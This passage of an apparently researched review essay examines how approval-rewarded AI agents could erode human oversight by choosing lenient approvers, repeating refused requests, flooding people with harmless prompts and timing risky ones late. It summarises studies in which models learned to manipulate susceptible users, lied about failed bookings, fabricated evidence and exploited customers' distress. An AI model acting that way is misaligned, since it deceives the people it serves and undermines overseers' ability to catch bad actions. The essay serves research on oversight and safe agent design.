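| One person at random | 36% | 4.2 |
| The sales director | 80% | 8.2 |
| Each in turn until one agrees | 94% | 9.5 |

The agent earned 7.3 by sending the loaded prompt to the office manager. It earns more by sending a plain, complete prompt to the sales director, and the approval looks the same in the log either way.

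The order in which the agent asks doesn't change the 94%, but it changes how many refusals the agent receives. Starting with the head of IT takes about 3.4 requests on average, and starting with the sales director takes about 1.5. An agent that is also penalized for each request would therefore start with the sales director, and four times out of five the log would contain no refusals.

Colleagues often share doubts, so their answers may not be independent. If the sales director would agree whenever any of the others would, asking all five would get at least one yes only 80% of the time.

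Selection also makes a yes weaker evidence that the change is a good idea. Suppose the probabilities above apply to changes that would harm the company, and half of all proposed changes are good. For a good change, the sales director says yes 95% of the time and each of the others 90%. A yes from someone picked at random then raises the chance that the change is good from 50% to 72%. A yes from the sales director raises it only to 54%, and a yes found by a search through all five people raises it only to 52%.

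The agent could identify the sales director quickly. After ten requests to him and ten to the office manager, the difference between their approval rates would typically be about twice its standard error. The Friday-evening pattern took a hundred requests at each time to show up as clearly. As with that pattern, the agent would not learn why the rates differed.

People also choose whom to ask. The child in Armstrong's example picks a career by choosing which parent to ask, and a researcher whose study one ethics board has rejected may be able to submit it to another. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested the boards with an invented study of a risky surgical gel. Two boards rejected it and a third approved it. The test shows how much a researcher could gain by trying several boards, but not how many researchers do so. The US Food and Drug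 Administration considered making researchers disclose earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it found too little evidence of a problem.

### Asking again after a refusal

An agent can also ask the same person again after a refusal. Someone who has turned down a request will probably turn it down again, so asking again helps less than it would if each answer were independent. If the office manager had an independent 40% chance of agreeing each time, two requests would succeed 64% of the time and three 78%. Suppose instead that in 30% of cases she will never agree, and that in the rest she says yes to four requests in seven. A single request still succeeds 40% of the time, but three succeed only 64% of the time, and no number of requests can succeed more than 70% of the time. The approvals gained by asking again come from cases where she was hesitating, and hesitation may have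 been the right response to an unclear prompt.

A second request is sometimes reasonable. If the office manager refuses because a provider keeps old versions for only thirty days, and the agent finds one that keeps them for a year, it should ask again. If the log keeps only the final answer, a reader can't tell this case from one in which the agent sent the same prompt three times.

Some agents already repeat actions that a system has blocked. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guardrail, a program that checks each action against rules before the agent can carry it out. When the guardrail gave no explanation, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked attempts at 141 actions, or about 1.9 per action. When the guardrail explained what was missing, the model made 1.4 per action. Explanations also helped agents fix the problem, for example by getting a confirmation they lacked. Across the five models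 tested, the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. These results show that some agents persist, but not that their persistence would wear a person down, because repeated attempts can't change a fixed rule.

The design guide *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that telling an agent only "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It suggests stating who or what refused, and ending the agent's turn after several refusals, but doesn't settle how many. Agents can also ask again because of a simple fault. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether models ask before acting when they should, some models asked again after a person had already approved. Once the test showed the models the text of the message they were to send, most did exactly what the person had approved.

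*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested requests to a reviewer that could change its mind, although the reviewer was a language model. Another model asked it to approve a proposal with a known flaw, such as code with a security weakness, and each side could send up to four messages. Instructing the requesting model to deceive the reviewer raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points. Instructing it to persuade without lying raised the rate by 19 points, but 57% of those conversations still contained a false claim.

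These gains include the effect of asking again. In the comparison runs, the conversation ended at the reviewer's first decision, while a model instructed to influence the reviewer could continue after a rejection. Smith and colleagues point this out, but their main figures do not separate the effect of better arguments from the effect of extra chances to get approval.

Their results also varied with the model being asked. In a separate test, two models negotiated a meeting time. Instructions to persuade lowered the requesting model's score in five of six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often offered a compromise that the requesting model rejected. The same instructions raised the score in seven of twelve pairings with the other two counterparts. An agent that could choose its counterpart would have a reason to avoid Claude Sonnet 4.6.

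### Models that learned which users to manipulate

In the negotiation test, the researchers told the models to exert influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for pleasing its users, without telling it to exert influence, and observed what it learned.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training that rarely behaved badly in most of their settings. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, as a substitute for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. After each round of conversations, the researchers took the best-rated sixteenth as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. They adjusted the model accordingly, collected new conversations with it and repeated the process until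 the ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as going back to heroin | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | Good news about a booking, although the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see this | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
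| Action advice | A good experience after the user tried something risky | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This version of the experiment assumed that every user would reward it, which is implausible for therapy, where many people would give a low rating to a counsellor who recommended heroin. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get good ratings from them, and the rest rewarded responsible advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, and gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

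Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and behave properly with everyone else. In one comparison, the model received two profiles of the same restaurant owner, who had written about shouting at his staff and his wife. It offered to explore the causes of his anger when the profile described him as open to feedback, but advised him to yell more often when the profile described him as easily led.

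The paper's average ratings show why selective behaviour was advantageous. The last column combines them for a population in which 2% of users are gameable.

| Version of the model | Gameable users | Other users | Combined average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

When some approvers fall for manipulation and others punish it, a model that manipulated everyone would do very badly, so training would discourage that. A model that manipulates only the approvers who fall for it gains from them and loses nothing with the others. An approver who would punish a misleading prompt therefore doesn't protect a colleague who would let it through, only herself.

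The profiles made the gameable users easy to spot, since "gullible" means nearly the same as "easy to manipulate". In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers changed the clues. In one version the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In the two hardest versions the model had no profiles. The users' opening messages were either subtly different or identical, so it had to rely largely on how they replied. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

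The colour result matters most for permission prompts. An agent does not need to understand why someone is easily persuaded if it has a label that correlates with being easily persuaded, such as an approver's name in a log. However, the experiment covers only part of what an approval-seeking agent would do, because the model adapted its replies to the users it was given and never chose whom to talk to. Choosing whom to ask is arguably easier than adapting replies, because the agent can send everyone the same prompt.

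The study also treated susceptibility as permanent. At a talk by Carroll (2024), *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, an audience member asked whether susceptibility might depend on a temporary state, as when a hungry person accepts bacon she would normally refuse. Carroll answered that the simulated users had fixed character traits. No one has tested whether a model would learn to pick out a normally careful approver who is temporarily susceptible.

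### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tested versions of this filter that used a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and one that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

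In booking assistance, filtering made the behaviour harder to detect. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge could see the tool's error message, and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception, yet it let through many replies like this one. Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after a filter removes one form of the behaviour.

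Standard safety tests mostly missed the change. On two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language, where lower scores are better, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10. The original model scored 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12. Adding safety examples improved some scores but did not stop the harmful replies in therapy conversations. The tests use general questions, without the user profiles that trigger the behaviour. A company that checked its agent's prompts with a few careful employees could likewise miss a problem that affects only the sales director.

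The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Some settings were also unrealistic, since a real booking tool doesn't fail every time. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and is far less capable than current models, although the same pattern appeared in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) compared with Llama's 8 billion. The study also rewarded good ratings rather than permission to act.

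Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a related effect with newer models. They trained two small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors, using records of London trials from 1674 to 1913, and rewarded them according to how much they raised a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Training with a stubborn juror, who began at 10% belief, increased the prosecutors' invented claims from about one per case to more than six. Nearly every case then contained an invention, compared with 73% after training with a neutral juror, who began at 50%. This suggests that sending every request to the strictest approver could teach an agent to lie more, if the agent controls the wording.

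Some of the fabrications seem to have been mistakes. As training continued, the models became worse at recognising false claims, including those that earlier versions had fabricated. But teaching them to detect fabrications did not make their arguments much more honest.

Wei and colleagues had more success with a penalty. Another model checked each argument for 11 kinds of misconduct, including false evidence and threats, and the prosecutor lost reward for each kind it used. This cut the number of kinds per case by 55% to 72%, depending on the model and its earlier training, but the prosecutors were less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts. The result gives some reason for optimism about changing the reward, but these models faced one type of juror throughout training, so it does not repeat the test with 2% of users.

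### When the operator supplies the goal

Larger and more recent models will also use a person's circumstances against her if the business running them tells them to promote a particular option. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday situations, each with two options. They first recorded which option each model recommended by default, then instructed it to promote the other one. The customer's message included either a sentence that revealed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or one that stated the opposite. Comparing the responses to these two versions shows whether the instruction led the model to exploit the vulnerability in particular.

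In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked the model whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials when it had not been given a goal. When it was told to promote the voucher, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Across 619,600 replies, 14 of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used distress or financial strain to do so. In the nine open-weight models, the goal increased exploitation of distress by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for customers who said they were calm. For financial strain, the difference was 10.4 points. Another version of the instruction promised the model 100 points if the customer chose the promoted option, and asked it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The differences then rose to 11.6 and 15.8 points. This version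 comes closest to a reward for approval, but the models were never trained on the points, so the study shows what models do when told to pursue a goal, not what they would learn from being rewarded.

The models exploited a customer's admission of lacking knowledge less than they exploited the opposite statement, by 3.4 points in the downloadable models. This offers little reassurance about the choice of approver, because the study counted a reply as exploitative only if it used the customer's situation as an argument or as pressure. An agent that sends the backup contract to the least informed approver gains from her ignorance without mentioning it.

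The models also differed widely. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's goal in at most 2.1% of replies under every instruction. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it more often, but was less likely to exploit a customer's money worries than a statement that money was no issue. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay to choose a seat, although its instructions were to sell her that option. Gemini-3.6-Flash's rate rose by 19.4 points for customers in distress and 21.6 points for those under financial strain. Developers can evidently build assistants that resist such goals, but buyers can't assume that a recent model will.

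Jiang and colleagues used invented situations and exchanges of one message and one reply, so they did not measure whether customers would have followed the advice. In their tests, detectors trained to spot exploitation were right 79% of the time from the reply alone, while general-purpose models acting as judges averaged at most 62%. Neither kind of detector would catch an agent that sends an honest prompt to the easiest approver, because the evidence would lie in the pattern of recipients across many requests, not in any single message.

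### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on permission and recorded whom, when or how it asks. The studies above each cover part of this. Williams and colleagues trained a model on approval of its replies, Wei and colleagues trained one on changes in belief, and Smith and colleagues measured permission but used instructions instead of training.

Researchers have trained agents to ask questions, but for different rewards. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewards questions that uncover missing information, and its training improved how well agents chose their questions on new tasks. *InquireMobile* (2025) trains a phone assistant to request human help, with rewards for choosing the correct type of action. *PACT* (2026), a system for robots that assist people, scores each decision about whether to ask, where c is the cost of a question:

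| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| The robot does not ask | −1 | 1 |

Under the scoring in this table, the robot earns the same for a necessary question whether the person says yes or no, so it has no direct reason to prefer a yes. It also has a reason not to ask twice. The scoring works only if someone can label which questions were necessary, which is easier in a training set than in an office.

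*AgentAsk* (2025) comes closest to studying how an agent chooses its approver, because it trains a controller to decide when, what, whom and how to ask. But the AI agents ask each other for clarification rather than approval, so choosing a lenient respondent has no particular advantage.

*MONA* (2025) describes a form of training on approval in which an overseer scores each of an agent's steps by how good its future consequences look. This gives the agent less reason to carry out long schemes. But the paper warns that some ways of producing these scores still give the agent a reason to influence the overseer. For example, if the overseer works out a score by finishing the task herself, the agent can gain by taking the first step of a bad plan and steering her towards the rest. This is an argument about incentives, and it concerns scores given during training rather than permission for a single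 action.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained models to persuade simulated listeners and found that most of the gain came from turning unresolved conversations into decisions, and less from avoiding rejection. If the same happened when agents were trained to get permission, they might learn to press people who had not made up their minds. The listeners were all language models, so the result may not hold for people.

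The missing experiment would not be hard to run with simulated approvers. Researchers could give an agent the five people from the start of this section, each with a fixed chance of saying yes, and let it choose whom to ask each time. One copy of the agent would earn a point for each approval, and another would earn a point whether the answer was yes or no. If only the first copy came to favour the sales director, the reward for approval would be the likely cause. Letting both copies ask again after a refusal would test persistence in the same way.

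## How repeated prompts stop being read

An agent can gain from repetition even if nobody ever refuses it. Suppose the office agent sends the office manager forty prompts in one morning, asking to open a spreadsheet, rename a folder, add a meeting to her calendar and so on. She rightly allows them all. The forty-first prompt sets out both backup contracts fully and fairly, but it appears in the same grey box as the others, and she clicks Allow within a second. After forty harmless prompts she no longer reads them, even if she is neither tired nor distracted.

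Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It happens without any decision to stop paying attention.

### How attention fades and returns

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from 1970. A person who sees something for the first time forms a mental model of it. When she sees it again, she unconsciously compares it with the model, and if the two match, she relies on the model and responds less to the thing itself. Each repetition strengthens the model. The model fades during a break, so the response partly recovers. A change in appearance also restores the response, because the thing no longer matches the model. By the same logic, people may respond weakly to a new prompt the first time they see it if it resembles their model of earlier ones.

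In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

Vance and colleagues followed the process in fifteen people over a five-day working week. Each person spent about half an hour a day in a scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw each of forty security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Their eyes paused an average of 9.1 times per picture on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Within a day, each repeat of a warning reduced the number of pauses by about 0.25, or roughly 0.8 between the first showing and the fourth. By the next day the number had risen again by about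 0.4, around half of that drop.

Every session also included twenty pictures the participants hadn't seen before, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness. Half of the warnings changed appearance between showings, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Attention to these declined more slowly. However, the sample was small, and looking at 260 pictures a day inside a scanner is very different from office work.

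### Three weeks of app permissions

For a more realistic test, Vance and colleagues secretly built an app store. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students had to install and rank three apps from it on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they knew this list. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

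Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warning design kept changing, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%. In the statistical model, each further warning of the fixed design multiplied the odds of a rejection by about 0.973. Over the roughly 71 warnings an average student saw in three weeks, this reduces the odds to about a seventh of their starting value. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a rejection at the next risky warning.

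If the office manager's refusals of the backup contract fell as far as the students' did with the fixed design, her approval rate would rise from 13% to 45%. Under the scoring used earlier, the agent's expected reward would rise from 2.2 to about 5.1 with no change to the prompt's wording.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some of them may have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the same was true of students whose warnings kept changing. The fixed design therefore seems responsible for about 21 points of the 32-point fall. The other 11 points could come from habituation or from students concluding that the warnings were empty.

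### Dialogs that make people look

Changing a warning's appearance makes people more likely to look at it. A stricter approach disables the risky button until they do something that draws their eyes to the important text. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried several versions in *Your Attention Please*. One makes people sweep the mouse across the text, another makes them retype it, and a third hides the text and reveals it over four seconds.

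Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialog designs on people they had deliberately habituated. Participants answered yes to as many identical dialogs as they could within a time limit. Then the text in one field changed and told them they could finish early by answering no. According to Vance and colleagues' review, only 14% noticed the change immediately. People who saw the designs Bravo-Lillo's team preferred were two to three times more likely to notice than those who saw an ordinary dialog. Designs that only changed colours and contrast did no better than the ordinary one.

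A 2014 follow-up showed people the dialog once, three times, twenty times, or as many times as they could answer it in 150 seconds before the text changed. With more repetition, the share who noticed the change immediately fell to about a third. Retyping worked well but stayed slow no matter how much people practiced, so the researchers recommended the mouse sweep.

This task was artificial because participants knew that the dialogs were part of an experiment and had good reason to hurry. In a more realistic experiment by the same team, people reviewing online games saw what looked like a request from their own computer to install software from "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". The best designs cut the share who accepted by up to half. Each person saw only one request, so the experiment did not test the effect of repetition.

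Having to sweep across the words "thirty days" would probably have helped the office manager. But someone has to choose the words, and an agent rewarded for her approval would be more likely to get it by choosing "$400 a month".

### When it makes sense not to read

People may also stop reading prompts because they have judged that reading them isn't worth the effort. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users who reject security advice are behaving rationally in economic terms. In his view, the effort of following the advice is a far greater burden than the direct losses from attacks it would prevent.

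His argument applies to permission prompts. Suppose careful reading takes the office manager thirty seconds per prompt, which costs the company 25 cents of her time. One prompt in 2,000 is harmful, and she catches half of those when she reads carefully. She then has to read 4,000 prompts to prevent one mistake, at a cost of $1,000. If the average mistake costs less than that, the company is better off if she clicks Allow every time without reading. If the agent adds nine harmless prompts for each one it used to send, the break-even point rises to $10,000. A rational approver will therefore read less as harmless prompts multiply, even if she never habituates.

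The office manager may set a different threshold for when a prompt is worth reading, because she does the reading but the company bears most of the loss. She also has to estimate how often prompts are harmful from what has gone wrong so far, and nobody will notice the damage from the backup contract until they need an old file.

People who approve a prompt without reading it may have rationally decided that reading isn't worth the effort, or they may have habituated to such prompts. The first group should start reading when more is at stake, but the second needs a prompt that looks different, even if the stakes stay the same.

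There is evidence for both. In an online study with 1,236 people, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of Bravo-Lillo's follow-up, then added a version in which correct answers earned a small bonus and a mistake wiped out everything a participant had earned so far. People made significantly fewer mistakes when they could lose money, and a larger bonus had a stronger effect. They were more careful after their first loss, though apparently only briefly. This suggests that some of the inattention in the earlier experiments was a reasonable response to having nothing to lose. But repetition still made people less attentive when money was at stake. And in Vance and colleagues' app store, a new colour or animation gave the students no information about the risk, so a purely rational student would have had no reason to respond to it.

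### Prompts that resemble other prompts

An approver can become habituated to a prompt she has never seen before. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, on what they believed were real websites. After each picture, they had to click Continue to dismiss a small box showing their score. Some people saw a security message after the first picture, while others saw it after fourteen score boxes. The percentages below are calculated from the odds reported in the study.

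| Security message | Resemblance to the score box | Accepted when seen first | Accepted after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location with this site | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |

The rise for the location request is clear. The rise for the add-on request is less certain, since its 95% interval includes the possibility of no change, and the fall for the spreadsheet could easily be chance. People also answered the location request faster after the score boxes, in roughly 3.1 seconds instead of 4.2. To check whether they were getting tired, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck in place of the security message. This group responded to the duck about as quickly after fourteen boxes as after none.

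The messages differed in content as well as appearance, which weakens the comparison between them. An unexpected request to save a program is suspicious in any design, particularly when it comes from a site with pictures of Batman. A later article with a similar title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two of them in the field. It finds that habituation spreads less to a warning that looks distinct or that users respond to in a different way. It also suggests that, because the spread is unconscious, it can affect even people who can easily tell a warning from an ordinary notification.

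A much larger experiment suggests that habituation can also spread from one company's software to another's. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that stressed the user's free choice made people less likely to consent, although the researchers had expected polite wording to help, as it does in social psychology. They argue that years of licence agreements, which users must accept to run a program, had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. They used response times and visits to the help page to tell careful answers from automatic ones. Politeness seemed to have a small positive effect, but automatic acceptance of the more familiar-looking dialogs outweighed it.

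This result is more persuasive than most laboratory findings because the users were making a real choice. However, Böhme and Köpsell inferred the habituation, because they couldn't know how many licence agreements each user had accepted before. If they are right, an approval-seeking agent that can choose the format of its requests has a reason to make them look like boilerplate. It would get fewer approvals with a courteous prompt that reminds the office manager she is free to refuse.

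Prompts can go unread for reasons other than repetition. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screen that listed an app's permissions before users installed it. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a talk that 17.5% of online survey respondents said they looked at permissions, and that 17% of laboratory participants did so. But 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Habituation might explain why someone stops reading a screen she once read, but these people may never have understood what the screen was for.

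### Warnings that people heed

The largest body of data, however, shows that users often heeded warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used Firefox and Chrome records to study more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords), and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm that a connection is secure. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work and that designers should not give up on them.

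Chrome's own SSL warnings did much worse, with users continuing past 70% of them. Google's researchers then tested six designs, which appeared 130,754 times in all. They later produced a new warning whose layout and colours steered people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, it increased the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%.

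This is strong evidence that design matters, but it doesn't show that the users who turned back had read the warning. The new warning made the safe option the easier one, and a user could follow its cues with no more thought than she had given the old one.

These figures do not contradict the research on habituation. They are averages over millions of appearances, so they do not show how one person's response changes between her first warning and her fiftieth. Most people also see such warnings rarely, and a warning that fills the whole browser window looks like nothing else on the screen. Akhawe and Felt themselves recommend that designers limit how many warnings users see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. An agent's permission prompts, by contrast, tend to be frequent, nearly identical and harmless.

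*When Tuning Out Helps* (Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia, 2025) proposes that habituation might be useful, because people who no longer read the warning labels on misleading videos may keep a quick reflex of caution. The evidence so far comes from a pilot study. Permission prompts probably don't have the same benefit, because people who get forty harmless requests learn to click Allow by reflex.

### An agent that controls its own requests

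The office agent can wear down the office manager's attention without planning to. It gets a point for every approval, which rewards it for sending many small requests. Her lapse on the forty-first is a side effect that is also rewarded. A bonus for each request would have the same result.

A small reward penalty for each prompt would discourage the agent from sending harmless prompts to habituate the office manager. If 71 harmless prompts raise the expected reward from the backup contract by 2.9 points, as in the earlier calculation, a penalty of just over 0.04 points per prompt cancels the gain. But the manager's habituation would help with every later request too, so the penalty would have to be larger if the agent had several such contracts to propose. The penalty would also discourage useful questions. The agent can learn to send harmless prompts for the sake of a later approval only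 if its training scores a stretch of work that includes both. If training scores each request separately, the agent cannot learn that Monday's trivial questions helped on Thursday.

Counting only permission prompts would miss part of the problem. Suppose the company limits the agent to five requests a day, but the agent also sends fifty messages such as "Report finished" in the same grey box, with an OK button where Allow would be. These messages don't count towards the limit because they aren't requests. If the Batman experiment is a good guide, they could still make the office manager quicker to accept the next real request.

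Because attention recovers after a break, the agent also has a reason to time its requests. The office manager will be most attentive to the first prompt after a weekend and least attentive at the end of a long run. The company would want the backup contract to come first on Monday morning, but an agent that learned from its log of approvals would tend to place it late in a batch. This order would look like ordinary sorting, with the small items first.

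A well-behaved agent cannot avoid the problem entirely, because it shares the office manager's attention with everything else on her screen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues cite a survey of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day. If a company runs six agents from different suppliers and all use the operating system's standard dialog box, each agent's harmless prompts make the others' important ones easier to miss. A supplier that halves its own prompts bears all the disadvantages, while its competitors get much of the benefit.

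## What has been measured on the permission prompts of AI agents

Most of the evidence on habituation comes from browser warnings, app stores and consent dialogs, but researchers and companies have begun to measure how people answer AI agents. The best-known figure is from Anthropic, which reports in its account of how it built auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic connects this with approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

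### What a 93% approval rate can mean

A 93% approval rate could come from an approver who reads every request or one who reads none. Suppose 7 of every 100 requests are bad. An approver who reads them all and refuses only the bad ones approves 93%. An approver who reads nothing and refuses 7% at random also approves 93%, but on average she lets through about 6.5 of the 7 bad requests.

More generally, let b be the share of requests that are bad, c the share of bad requests the approver catches, and f the share of harmless requests she refuses. Then

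refusal rate = b · c + (1 − b) · f

A company can read the refusal rate from its log, but not b, c or f. For most agents, b is probably well below 7%. If one request in 1,000 is bad, even a perfect approver refuses only 0.1% of requests because they are bad. Nearly all her other refusals must have ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different command, so the company can't use them to judge whether she would notice a dangerous request.

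The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier is a later figure, from August 2026. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% rejection rate for plans, the outlines Claude Code can present before it starts work. The rejections show that users are willing to say no. However, even careful users would reject plans more often, because a plan contains many choices that someone might want to change and a command to list the files in a folder contains almost none.

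The approval rate also leaves out actions that users allowed in advance. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### Planting a bad request

A company can tell the two approvers apart by mixing requests it knows to be bad in with the real ones, and blocking those actions even if they are approved. If it plants twenty, the careful approver refuses all of them and the random one refuses one or two. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, along with records of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It argues that if approvals are only a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest.

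Anthropic tested permission prompts on 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

If the testers had refused prompts at random, at the 3% rate of ordinary Claude Code users, about 32 of them would have stopped the command. So they were probably paying some attention at first, though by the end of long sessions they did little better than chance. This comparison is rough because the testers may have refused harmless prompts more than 3% of the time.

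The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they owned, and the experiments with bonuses showed that people read more carefully when they have something to lose. The testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result to support making its automatic reviewer the default, after that reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a bad request in real work could be much harder to spot.

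*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar kind of approval in real work, the review of code written by AI agents. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

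Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because a reviewer who had come to trust the agents for good reason would still inspect the code as closely as before. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved, and the agents received updates during the study. Planting faulty code among the changes would help distinguish better code from less careful reviewing.

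### Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an August 2026 study in which 113 American adults who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and messages. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach actions, which go beyond the task the user has given, such as reading their private messages.

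Each participant used one of three permission designs:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people relied on an AI reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people first wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Each rule let the assistant act automatically, made it ask first or forbade the action. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

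All the prompts used the same plain descriptions. The table shows how often people approved an overreach action when prompted about it.

| Overreach action | Asked about every action | Asked after AI review | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
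| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants using all three designs reported feeling in control, but those who had written their own rules approved the most overreach. Most of their rules (114 of 140) left the decision for later by requiring the assistant to ask first. As a result, participants in this group clicked to approve 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and only 15 ran automatically.

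Part of the difference in approval rates comes from who saw the prompts. People who forbade the assistant to read private information never received a prompt about their messages, so those who received one were probably more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap. Counting the actions that rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of overreach actions went ahead among people who set rules, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action.

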